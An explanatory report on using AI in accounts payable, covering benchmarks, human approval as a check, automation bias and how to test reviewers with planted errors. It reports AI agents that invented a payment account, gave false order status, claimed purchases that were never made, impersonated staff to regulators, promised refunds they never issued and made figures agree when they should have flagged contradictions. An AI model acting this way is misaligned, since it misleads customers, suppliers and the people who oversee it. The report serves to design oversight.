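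GPT-5 did best, with an exactly correct balance sheet for 46% of the ordinary bundles. A firm can avoid some of the other models' failures by letting its accounting software calculate the totals. The balance sheets DeepSeek Chat wrote itself were right only 7% of the time, but when a ledger program added up the model's entries, the result was right 47% of the time.

Wrong citations are harder to fix. In the closest examination of the problem, which tested Gemini 3 Flash on a subset of the bundles, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. A stronger instruction to cite carefully lowered that share by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing every irrelevant document lowered it by 26.4 points. This matters for products from vendors such as Tipalti, which promise a reason for each value, because a reviewer who follows a wrong citation will check the entry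 against the wrong invoice.

Accuracy also fell sharply as the work got harder. Gemini 3 Flash produced a correct balance sheet for roughly nine in ten of the easiest bundles, which contain about 8 to 12 documents and involve only basic tax. It got almost none of the hardest bundles right, which combine issues such as leases, foreign currency and deferred tax. Adding irrelevant documents also lowered accuracy, but the harder accounting caused most of the decline.

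As a remedy, the researchers told three of the models when their balance sheet disagreed with their own entries and let them revise it once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But on the contradictory bundles, the rate of correctly identifying the contradiction fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash, though the last drop could be chance. According to Tumpati and colleagues, the feedback pushed the models to reconcile the figures when they should have questioned the documents. The same could easily happen in AP if an invoice system returns every mismatch to the model until the totals agree, and a supplier's wrong bill might then pass as correct.

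FinBalance used clean text, so it didn't test how well the models read poor scans or handwriting. The models it tested are older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, which would probably score higher. The side effect was much larger in some models than in others, so a buyer would need to test for it in the product they are considering.

### Applying the scores to an invoice queue

A firm should not use any of these scores as the error rate in its loss estimate. Most APEX-Accounting tasks need several files and contain deliberate traps, while a routine invoice comes from a known supplier and has one order to match. Claude Fable 5 missed 43.6% of the criteria, and using that figure would greatly overstate the errors on routine invoices.

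DualEntry's classification questions are more like invoice coding, but there are too few of them to measure accuracy precisely. If a model gets 12 of 13 right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 64% to 99.8% (95% confidence interval). On 5,000 invoices a month, that would mean between about 10 and 1,800 errors.

The benchmarks are more informative about where errors are likely to occur. DualEntry and FinBalance both found that models did well on simple items and much worse when the work combined several steps or rules. An invoice queue contains both kinds. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4,500 of 5,000 invoices are simple and the other 500 involve part-deliveries, credit notes or unclear contracts. If the system got 99% of the simple invoices and 60% of the difficult ones right, it would make 45 errors on the simple invoices and 200 on the difficult ones, an overall error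 rate of 4.9%. The difficult invoices, a tenth of the total, would account for about four-fifths of the errors.

This supports using a model to propose codes for simple invoices, and using the firm's own results to decide whether the task moves to level 3. Month-end reconciliations and accruals should stay at level 2, where an accountant opens the supporting documents before committing anything. Sending the difficult invoices to people would prevent most of the errors, provided the system can identify those invoices. An invoice without an order is easy to identify, but the law firm's $23,500 would have been much harder to spot because the two balances agreed and nothing in the reconciliation looked like an exception.

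## When a human approval is a real check

A firm that considers a level 2 task safe because "a person approves everything" is assuming a high catch rate, often without having measured it. Managers' confidence is a poor substitute for that measurement. The article *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) reports a survey in which 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company.

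An approval needs five things to work as a check.

| Condition | A real check | An approval in name only |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | The clerk opens the invoice and the order | The clerk reads the system's summary of them |
| Time | The day's queue fits the hours available | The clerk has a few seconds for each item |
| Competence | The clerk could do the task without the system | The clerk has never coded an invoice |
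| Power to refuse | Refusing is as easy as approving | Refusing means filling in a form and annoying the budget holder |
| Frequent enough errors | The clerk regularly finds something wrong | The clerk hasn't seen a wrong item for months |

One missing condition can make the check fail. Even a skilled accountant with plenty of time can't find a misread total if the screen shows only the misread figure.

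### How often a person is involved at all

Many automated workflows have no approval step to assess. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) traced where each model's output went in 6,003 workflows that users had published on n8n, a platform where people with little programming experience can connect apps and language models.

| Where the model's output goes | Workflows | Share |
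|---|---|---|
| To an outside action, through rules or other processing steps | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Straight to an outside action | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| To no outside action that the researchers detected | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| To an outside action, with a person's approval on the way | 167 | 2.78% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

In 68.32% of the workflows, then, a model's output could reach another service without a person in between. The workflows are public templates, to which a firm may add its own approvals, so the figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of companies work this way. The outside actions also include minor ones, such as posting a chat message. But the 2.78% may overstate human approval, because the researchers counted a workflow as human-approved if even one of its paths included an approval.

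One of the workflows tracks invoice payments. Someone uploads an invoice, software turns it into text, and a model extracts the supplier and the amounts. Scripts then tidy the model's answer, look for duplicates and compare the invoice with existing records. Only ambiguous cases go to a person, who marks the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archives it. Tang and colleagues point out that these checks don't compare the extracted values with the original invoice. If the model reads $3,500 as $8,500 and nothing else looks odd, the wrong amount can enter the database without anyone seeing it.

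### What the reviewer looks at

Emett and colleagues' guidance for COSO distinguishes between reliance and non-reliance on AI output, and finance teams can apply this distinction to any approval. In their example of reliance, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and management approves the posting using only the AI's output. That output is then part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting works. In their example of non-reliance, AI suggests the matches, but the person responsible for the control repeats the matching on all the items or on a sample and documents the review. The log would show an approver's name in both cases, so the name alone doesn't show whether anyone repeated the matching.

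The guidance permits reliance, but the firm then needs evidence about the AI. The firm has to document the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose any samples, and keep records of how staff resolved exceptions.

A clerk who redoes the work on a sample of items is not relying on the system's output, but this protects few individual items. If the clerk redoes a random 40 of the day's 400 matches and finds 80% of the errors among them, the check catches only 8% of the day's errors on average. The sample is more useful for monitoring the system, because it would show a sudden rise in errors.

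How many errors a reviewer catches can depend on how much of the source it checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model reviewed drafts that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Some drafts contained one wrong figure, such as one from an earlier period or one with two digits transposed. Each lookup showed the model one line of a company's accounts. With one lookup it caught a third of the errors, and with nine it caught them all. The test doesn't measure how people behave, but a clerk who opens one document out of five has a similar problem.

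The system's explanations are a weak substitute for the source document. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A paragraph about why a bill belongs in Repairs may therefore help less than a picture of the invoice with the relevant line highlighted. The picture also has to be of the right document, because Tumpati and colleagues found that a model often cited the wrong document for a correct entry.

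Improving the review screen doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people missed small but important errors in an agent's work. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A buyer should ask a vendor what share of errors reviewers catch, since reviewers may like a screen that doesn't help them find more.

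### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose a system sends one clerk 400 proposals a day. At 60 seconds each, reviewing them takes 6 hours 40 minutes, which is most of a working day. At 10 seconds each, it takes 67 minutes. A firm that sets aside about an hour for the job therefore allows the clerk about 10 seconds per proposal, which is enough time to read the supplier's name and the amount but not to compare them with an order.

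Even 60 seconds may be too short for difficult invoices. In *Better Bill GPT* (2025), reviewers took between 194 and 316 seconds per legal invoice. At that pace, 400 invoices would take about 22 to 35 hours, a full day's work for three to five people. Legal invoices usually take longer to check than invoices for office supplies, so a firm should time its own staff on its own invoices.

If the clerk has only two hours, they can properly review 120 proposals. The firm can send them the 120 riskiest and treat the other 280 as level 3, with limits and later sampling. This is safer than asking the clerk to sign all 400, because the firm knows which items nobody has checked. As in the loss estimate, leaving some low-value codes unreviewed may cost less than reviewing them.

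People who face long queues of prompts can also get used to them and start to approve without looking. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identify this "approval fatigue" as a core weakness of such prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle computer files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt lacked information the user needed to make an informed decision. Some of these prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In AP, "Approve batch 1187?" has the same fault. "Pay $48,200 to 31 suppliers, two of them with new bank accounts" would let the approver check the total, the number of suppliers and the new accounts.

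### What accountants did with an AI's suggestions

The closest field evidence comes from *Human + AI in Accounting* (*Journal of Accounting Research*, 2026), by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. They surveyed 277 accountants and worked with a company that makes AI-based accounting software. They analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

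Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't, CFO Dive reported. They finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner and shifted about 8.5% of their time (roughly 3.5 hours a week) from data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality. Their ledgers also used 12% more accounts, which Choi and Xie treat as a sign of more detailed reporting.

Neither the faster close nor the extra detail shows that the entries were correct. A system that spread expenses over the wrong accounts could also increase the number of accounts in use, and a reviewer who approved everything unread would close the month sooner. The comparison is also weak because the firms had chosen to use AI and may have already differed from other firms. Choi and Xie acknowledged this when they registered a trial in 2024, and therefore planned to assign AI to accountants at random.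 In the pilot, accountants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it, according to the economics blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025).

But higher accuracy doesn't show that people catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose accountants working alone get 90% of codes right and the AI gets 95% right. Accountants who accept every suggestion unread will improve to 95% without catching any of the AI's mistakes.

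The study's findings on experience are more relevant to the catch rate. The software attached a confidence score to its suggestions. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, reports that senior accountants stepped in when the score dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept outputs flagged as uncertain. Choi and Xie, as quoted by CFO Dive, are more cautious, saying that less experienced accountants "may rely on the AI even when its confidence is low" or may underuse its suggestions. More experienced accountants also used AI more for categorising transactions and less for accruals, which matches models' strengths and weaknesses on the benchmarks.

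Many AP products send low-confidence items to a person, and these results suggest that the choice of person matters a lot. If the uncertain items go to the newest clerk, the firm may gain little from flagging them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that a high confidence score doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so a firm should check whether high-scoring items are right more often than low-scoring ones before it lets staff skim them.

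### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, such as a clerk posting a wrong code the system suggested. It also leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem the system didn't flag, such as a duplicate invoice. Researchers can measure over-reliance directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

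*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI suggestion beside each one. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers' rate of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

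Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate before seeing the AI's advice. They dropped a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and the advice corrected a mistake in another 29. Time pressure didn't make the switches from right to wrong more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public followed wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US military academy.

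These percentages aren't directly comparable. The pathologists' 7%, for example, is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. The order of the steps probably matters too, since *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. For a small number of difficult items, an AP team could hide the proposed code until the accountant has entered their own. Doing this for 400 routine items a day would remove most of the time the AI saves.

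There is also evidence that laboratory experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found the bias with four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that didn't find the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine did the same, and they found much weaker effects. AP clerks are more like those experts, though they see far more items in a day than most experiments include.

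Auditors sometimes make the opposite mistake. Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois's business school, describes experiments in which auditors who felt that AI threatened the value of their skills discounted good AI-based advice. When a clerk rejects a correct proposal, it does less harm than approving a wrong one, but it still delays payments to suppliers.

### Competence and the power to refuse

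A professional licence doesn't guarantee that a reviewer can judge a particular task. Asianet Newsable's *AI vs Accountants* reports that Mercor gave four month-end scenarios to 12 licensed accountants with an average of 5.5 years' experience. They averaged 37% accuracy, with individual scores from 0% to almost 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% across 20 attempts. Mercor says the tasks suited AI. Checking an answer against its source is also usually easier than producing it, but approval from a reviewer who would have scored 0% alone adds little.

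Competence can also fade, or never develop, if the system does all the work. The Daily Upside's *Accounting's AI Boom Is Widening the Experience Gap* cites an internal PwC presentation that projected the firm would hire about a third fewer junior associates in the US by 2028. Junior jobs are where people have traditionally learned to spot mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating staff between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. In AP, each clerk could code one batch a week without suggestions, and the firm could also compare those codes with the AI's.

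A competent reviewer still needs to be free to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a form with six fields, the software encourages approval. Measuring clerks only by how many invoices they clear does the same.

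Reviewers also need a way to say that they can't tell. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments, not yet peer reviewed, in which people answered questions about small details in films. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. Across the experiments, access to AI lowered accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2%. An approval screen could offer a third button, "send to someone else", and a time limit after which an unanswered item goes to a manager. An unanswered item should never be treated as approved. Tang and colleagues describe an n8n workflow with such a time limit.

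### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

A firm can test whether a reviewer is checking carefully by planting known errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. This gives better evidence than asking clerks, because people often don't notice when their attention slips. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found this in a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI.

Someone other than the reviewer, such as an internal auditor, should prepare the test. They take invoices whose correct treatment is settled and change one thing in each proposal, such as the total, the tax code or the supplier. They add the altered items to the normal queue, unmarked, a few at a time. Forty errors over 20 working days means two a day among 400 proposals. A separate rule has to stop every planted item from being posted or paid, whatever the reviewer decides. Staff should know that the firm runs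 such tests, but not which items are planted.

Suppose the reviewer catches 28 of the 40 errors. The catch rate is 70%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%. In the loss estimate, the system made 200 coding errors a month, each costing $20 if it got through. The monthly loss would be $720 at a catch rate of 82% and $1,800 at 55%. A larger test is therefore worthwhile only if that difference would change the firm's decision.

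The total can hide a low catch rate for one type of error. The 28 might include all 20 of the wrong amounts but only 8 of the 20 wrong account codes, because amounts are easy to compare and codes need judgement. The reviewer's catch rate for codes would then be only 40%. The firm should also count the correct proposals that the reviewer refuses, since someone who refused everything would score 100% on the planted errors. A reviewer who wrongly refuses 5% of 384 correct proposals a day would create about 19 unnecessary queries.

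*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used the same method on AI reviewers, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An AP test should therefore include missing items, such as a credit note that the system failed to deduct, as well as wrong ones. Litvak cautions that planted errors may differ from natural ones, so a firm should base its own on mistakes it has found.

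A second approver may add less than expected. If two people each caught 70% of errors independently, together they would catch 91%. But they may read the same summary, or each may assume the other has checked. Banks have sent payments by mistake after several people approved them. The firm can test this by sending the planted errors to both approvers and counting how many get through.

The test can also change the behaviour it measures. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who sees 400 a day encounters a real error about once every two and a half days. Planting two more a day makes errors six times as frequent, which may keep the reviewer more alert than usual. The measured catch rate would then be higher than the rate on ordinary days. A firm can deal with this by continuing to plant errors after the test ends, so that the reviewer always has something to find.

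## Drafting supplier messages and answering queries

Companies often start using AI in AP for supplier correspondence. The research firm Forrester calls this work a "natural entry point", and Microsoft's *Reimagining Supplier Communications with Dynamics 365 Supplier Communications Agent* claims that purchasing staff often spend up to half their day on it. It also looks safe, because a drafted email changes no record and a clerk can usually check it against the invoice in seconds and delete it if it is wrong.

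The commit step here is sending. Forrester describes agents that skip the draft and answer routine queries in real time, passing on only those that need judgement. In some products, a single setting controls whether the agent drafts messages or sends them. Microsoft's *Follow up on purchase orders by using the Procurement Agent (production-ready preview)* describes an agent that finds orders a supplier has not confirmed or has not delivered on time, and drafts a reminder for the buyer to edit and send. An administrator can turn on automatic sending, which is off by default. The reminders then come from the agent's address instead of the buyer's, and they must carry a footer, such as a note that AI helped to write the email.

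### Five kinds of message, from lowest risk to highest

Summarising a supplier's account for a colleague carries the least risk, because the text stays inside the firm. If a budget holder asks what the firm owes and the summary leaves out a $400 credit note, a clerk can find the error by comparing the total with the ledger. A missing fact that doesn't change the total, such as a dispute from last spring, is harder to notice.

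Answering "Where is my payment?" is riskier because the reply goes to an outsider, although the model has little to decide. "Matched", "approved" and "released" mean different things, and a supplier who reads "approved" may expect the money tomorrow. Models also get the status wrong. Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, found that its agents sometimes gave customers false information about their orders. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), this can happen when the correct information no longer fits in the text the model can process at once, or when the agent doesn't look it up. An AP agent should therefore look up the invoice for every reply, even if it answered the same supplier an hour ago.

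Requesting a missing order number makes work for the supplier and usually holds up the invoice. If the number was on the invoice's second page all along, the firm pays late for no reason. The supplier may also send a second copy of the invoice, and the firm could end up paying both. The request can also go to the wrong person. When Microsoft's agent groups its reminders by supplier and nobody has marked a main address, it picks one of the supplier's email addresses arbitrarily, which could belong to a salesperson who has left.

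Disputing an amount takes judgement, and careless wording can cost money. An email that offers to pay $3,100 of a $3,500 bill accepts most of the debt before anyone has inspected the goods. Models can also give in under pressure. One of Andon Labs' shop agents was selling $50 of store credit for $1 when a customer asked to buy 1,000 of these credits. The agent first offered $1,000 of credit for $1,000, but agreed to $50,000 of credit when the customer told it to redo the sum. An AP agent might similarly drop a valid dispute after a firm reply from the supplier.

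A promised payment date is the riskiest of the five because the model can't ensure that the payment goes out on time. That depends on approvals, the firm's cash and whoever releases the payment batch, and the supplier may rely on that date to pay its staff. The newspaper Daily Sabah reported that an agent in a simulated vending business told customers it would issue refunds and never did.

### How each failure shows

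| Failure | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoice status | "Paid", for an invoice that is on hold | The supplier checks its bank account and complains within days |
| Another supplier's data disclosed | Open invoices of a company with a similar name | Perhaps never, unless the recipient reports it |
| Debt conceded | "We agree that the full $3,500 is due" | The buyer tries to dispute the bill and the supplier produces the email |
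| Date conceded | "You will have the money on Friday" | The supplier calls the following Monday |
| Bank details wrongly stated or confirmed | A fraudster's account confirmed as the one on file | The real supplier asks for its money, perhaps weeks later |

Disclosure of confidential information is the hardest error to detect because the recipient may benefit from it. For example, a supplier who is mistakenly emailed a competitor's prices can use them in its next negotiation and has little reason to mention the email.

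In a similar case from the COSO guidance by Emett and colleagues, an AI copilot drafted emails to customers that occasionally contained internal jargon and details of unpublished product plans. The company added filters, required human review before anyone could share a draft externally, and began monitoring for patterns of sensitive output. In another example, a draft letter to shareholders contained undisclosed financial forecasts. The company then configured the assistant to block unpublished figures unless the investor relations team had validated them.

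Human review alone is a weak defence against this kind of leak, since an AP clerk may not know which prices or payment terms are confidential. Filters can miss it too, because a competitor's price looks like any other price. It is safer to give the model only the records of the supplier it is writing to, so that it has no other supplier's data to disclose. The software should choose those records by supplier number, because two suppliers can have nearly the same name.

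### The shopkeeper that invented a payment account

A model can also make up payment details. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, but for a time the agent told them to send money to an account it had made up. Anthropic doesn't say how many customers received these instructions or whether anyone lost money. The agent also quoted prices without doing any research, and customers talked it into discounts.

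A model that drafts supplier emails could get the firm's account number wrong. An AP department mostly sends money, so this risk arises mainly when a supplier owes it a refund. If the firm has paid a bill twice and the model writes to ask for the money back, the email has to include the account number. A program should insert that number from a stored field, so that the model never writes the digits.

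Loss-making weeks largely disappeared in later versions of the shop, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025). One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It then tended to quote higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. The agent also received a tool for creating payment links. The report doesn't mention the invented account, so it is unclear whether these changes fixed that problem.

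The agent was still too eager to please. Anthropic had added a second agent, in the role of chief executive, partly to stop the first from giving away so much. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the second agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and, according to Anthropic, had many of the same blind spots.

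*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 journalists at Fortune asked an agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, but when it faced dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. Accounts payable inboxes also receive many requests at once at month-end. If an agent answers from its own notes, it may report a payment that nobody has made, so its replies should draw on the ledger and the bank's confirmations.

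Andon Labs' café in Stockholm shows how unreviewed emails can affect the people who receive them. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account that the AI agent in charge often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change its own mistaken orders. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Willison, a software developer, argues that a person should stay involved in any outgoing action that affects other people, because those people have not agreed to take part in the experiment. A firm also has a practical reason to review its emails, since suppliers who receive a stream of corrections may start to ignore what it sends.

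### One query, handled twice

In this invented example, a supplier called Marlow Machines emails on Monday morning to ask where its payment for invoice INV-104 is. The invoice is for $3,500 of equipment, and the accounting system lists it as approved and due for payment in Friday's batch. Half an hour earlier, the warehouse told an AP clerk that one part had arrived damaged. She plans to put the invoice on hold but hasn't yet.

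The model reads the system and writes: "We have approved invoice INV-104 for $3,500 in full, and you will receive payment on Friday."

If this is a draft, it goes to the clerk, who knows about the damaged part. She takes about a minute to replace the sentence with one saying that the firm is checking the delivery and that the buyer will call by Wednesday.

If the reply is sent automatically, the supplier, Marlow, receives it before the clerk opens her inbox. The clerk puts the invoice on hold at eleven, so no money arrives on Friday. On Monday, Marlow's bookkeeper calls and quotes the email. The buyer had wanted $600 off for the damaged part, but has to explain why the firm approved the full amount and gives up the claim to keep the supplier's goodwill.

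The clerk would have caught the damaged part when reviewing the email before sending it, because she knew about the damage and the system had no record of it. She could also have seen that the model had promised payment on a date that was only scheduled and had accepted the full amount, when Marlow had asked only where its payment was. A fixed template could have prevented those two errors without her help, but it could not have accounted for the damage. A clerk who approved the email because it read well would have missed all three problems, as reviewers who rely too much on AI often do.

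If a clerk costs $30 an hour and takes 45 seconds to review a reply, each review costs about 38 cents. If a wrong reply costs $20 in phone calls and corrections, automatic sending saves money as long as it lets through fewer than about 190 extra wrong replies per 10,000. If a wrong reply costs $600, the limit is about 6 per 10,000. It therefore makes sense to automate only replies in which a mistake would cost little.

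### Which replies could go out automatically

A reply that gives a verified contact the status of one invoice meets that test, as long as the agent's login can read records but not change them.

A familiar name is not enough to verify a contact. Andon Labs' agents once saw only the names of people who messaged them on Slack. Someone copied an employee's profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person had to make the final purchase. In AP, the software should match the sender's full email address against the supplier master file and send the reply to the address on file, so that someone who forges the sender's address never sees the answer.

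A criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox could use automatic replies to learn when a large payment is due, then request a change of bank details just before it. Automatic replies should therefore reveal as little as possible. The system can require the invoice number and amount before it answers, and then give only that invoice's status.

The model can be limited to recognising the question and finding the invoice number, while a fixed template supplies the wording. In the example, Marlow would have received "Invoice INV-104: approved". That message would have been out of date two hours later, but it would not have included a promised date or the full amount. Suppliers will often write back to ask when they will be paid, so the template could add the contractual due date, labelled as such, since both sides already know it.

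| Reply | Send automatically? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation that an invoice arrived | Yes | It says nothing about whether the firm will pay |
| Status of one invoice | Yes, to a verified contact | The template takes the status from the ledger |
| Date and amount of a past payment | Yes, to a verified contact | The bank has confirmed the payment |
| Request for an order number | Sometimes | A clerk or a reliable rule has established that the number is missing |
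| Full statement of account | No | One mix-up discloses many invoices |
| Position on a disputed amount | No | It may concede a debt or damage a valid claim |
| Promise of a future payment date | No | The payment still depends on other people |
| Anything that states or confirms bank details | No | A mistake could send a whole payment to the wrong account |

Emails that fit none of these categories should go to a person. Microsoft's *Explain the capabilities of the Supplier Communications Agent* describes an agent that sorts supplier emails about purchase orders by intent and leaves unclear ones for manual review. But the agent can also cancel an order in response to an email, so a firm should score it as a system that changes purchase orders.

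Limiting the agent to one automatic reply per invoice, and sending any follow-up to a clerk, would prevent a flood of corrections like the café's. It would also make it harder to persuade the agent to change its answer. Andon Labs' shop agent agreed to the $50,000 of credit only after the customer had objected to its first answer.

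## Coding expenses and proposing invoice matches

Suppliers often point out a wrong email, but they have no reason to complain about a wrong account code because they still receive the right amount. The firm may discover the error only when a manager asks why the repairs budget has run out. A wrong match can cost more because it can lead the firm to pay an overcharge. Both tasks can run at level 2, where the proposed code or match stays on a draft invoice until a clerk accepts it.

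### How a system proposes a code

A coding system can draw on the invoice, the firm's past treatment of the same supplier, and the chart of accounts. The simplest method uses only past treatment. *Transaction Categorization with Relational Deep Learning in QuickBooks* (2025) describes one such method in QuickBooks, an accounting program. The software extracts the other business's name from the transaction and standardises its spelling. It then looks up the company's earlier transactions with that business and similar ones, and chooses a category by weighted vote. New users have little transaction history, so the researchers added a model that also learns from other companies.

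Voting also repeats old mistakes. If a clerk wrongly coded a cleaning company's first three bills to Repairs, the system will propose Repairs for the fourth, and each time someone accepts that proposal, Repairs gains another vote.

Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan (2026), in *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation*, measured how much an invoice's text helps to categorise it, compared with using the supplier alone. They used 2,168 real invoices from seven clients of a UK accountancy firm, which the firm's accountants had already sorted into 12 categories. They compared a baseline that gave each invoice its supplier's most frequent category with SBERT, a language model small enough to train on a single graphics card in about ten minutes. Trained on the firm's invoices and given a short description of each client's business, SBERT categorised 96% of invoices correctly and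 beat the baseline.

A larger general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B, did much worse when given the list of categories with definitions but no training on the firm's invoices. The data were confidential, so the researchers could not test the leading commercial models, which might have done better. The 96% is somewhat inflated because the study left out the 30 rarest categories, which held about a tenth of the original invoices.

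### Where the proposed codes go wrong

Methods that rely on history don't work for new suppliers. When Ceccherini and colleagues tested the systems on a client whose invoices they had kept out of the training data, the supplier baseline's performance fell sharply. SBERT needed about 100 of the new client's invoices to reach an F1 score of 0.9. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model misses items in a category and when it puts the wrong items there. A firm that buys a subsidiary should therefore expect to review at least the subsidiary's first hundred or so invoices by hand.

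Some codes depend on facts that the invoice doesn't contain. A supermarket bill for peppers and a chocolate cake could be for a restaurant's stock or a director's family dinner. Stock belongs in Purchases, while the dinner belongs in the director's loan account, which records what a director owes the company. SBERT scored only 0.53 on the loan account category, compared with about 0.44 for the supplier baseline. SBERT's score rose to 0.71 when it was also given the client's type of business. To settle the remaining cases, someone has to find out who paid and what the goods were for.

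The study gave each invoice one category, but many invoices need several. A $5,000 bill might cover a machine, its delivery, a year's maintenance and a day's training. Delivery usually counts as part of the machine's cost, while the firm spreads the maintenance over the year and expenses the training immediately. A system that codes by supplier would put the whole bill in Equipment. Coding each line separately avoids this, and a fixed rule can check that the lines add up to the total.

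Tax treatment can also depend on how the firm used what it bought. In the UK, a business can usually reclaim the value added tax (VAT) on a travelling employee's dinner but not on a dinner to entertain clients, and the two restaurant bills may look identical. A model can suggest the type of purchase, and the software can then use a fixed table to assign the tax code. The software can also check the code's tax rate by dividing the tax on the bill by the net amount. If the bill charges 20% and the proposed code is for 5%, one of them is wrong. This check doesn't show whether the firm can reclaim the tax.

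Many firms record any purchase below a set amount as an expense rather than an asset. The $3,500 machine part from earlier needs judgement if it is above that limit. It is probably an asset if it extends the machine's life, and probably a repair if it only restores the machine to working order. Supplier history doesn't help when the same supplier sells parts for both purposes. A model can find the engineer's work order and show the accountant the relevant sentence, which is more useful than an account number alone.

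### A three-way match, worked through

Suppose a firm orders 100 units at $12.00 each. The warehouse receives 96, and the supplier bills for 100 at $12.50.

| Document | Quantity | Unit price | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | 100 | $12.00 | $1,200 |
| Record of goods received | 96 | $12.00 (from the order) | $1,152 |
| Invoice | 100 | $12.50 | $1,250 |

The invoice is $98 more than the value received. Of this, $50 is for the four missing units at the invoiced price (4 × $12.50), and $48 is the extra 50 cents on each of the 96 units that arrived (96 × $0.50). A firm could also value the missing units at the ordered price, which gives $48 for quantity and $50 for price. Both methods are valid, but the software should always use the same one, or its monthly totals for short deliveries and overcharges won't be comparable.

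With tolerances of 5% on price and 2% on quantity, the 50-cent price difference passes at about 4.2% of $12.00, but the four-unit quantity difference fails at about 4.2% of the 96 received, so the invoice becomes an exception. If the firm had compared the invoice only with the order, the quantities would have agreed and the $1,250 would have passed.

The price tolerance can also lose the firm money. If the supplier corrects the quantity and keeps its price, the firm pays 96 × $12.50, or $1,200. This equals the value of the original order, so someone comparing the two totals would see nothing wrong, although the firm has paid $48 too much. One such order a week adds up to about $2,500 a year in overcharges. A dollar limit alongside the percentage limit, and a report of suppliers whose prices are always slightly high, would expose the pattern.

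Fixed rules should do all of this arithmetic, including subtracting units that the supplier has already billed. A model is useful before and after the arithmetic. For example, if the order lists "bolt, hex, M8, zinc" and the invoice lists "M8 ZP hexagon screws, 4 cases", a model can propose that these are the same item in cases of 25. The buyer should confirm the case size once, and the software can then store it and do the conversion.

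When a match fails, the model can search the emails for a reason and draft an explanation for the buyer, with the software inserting the figures: "Billed for 100, received 96. The warehouse reported four units damaged on Tuesday." The model should not be able to change a quantity to make the documents agree. In the FinBalance tests, some models became worse at reporting contradictions after researchers told them their totals didn't balance.

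### Finding duplicate invoices

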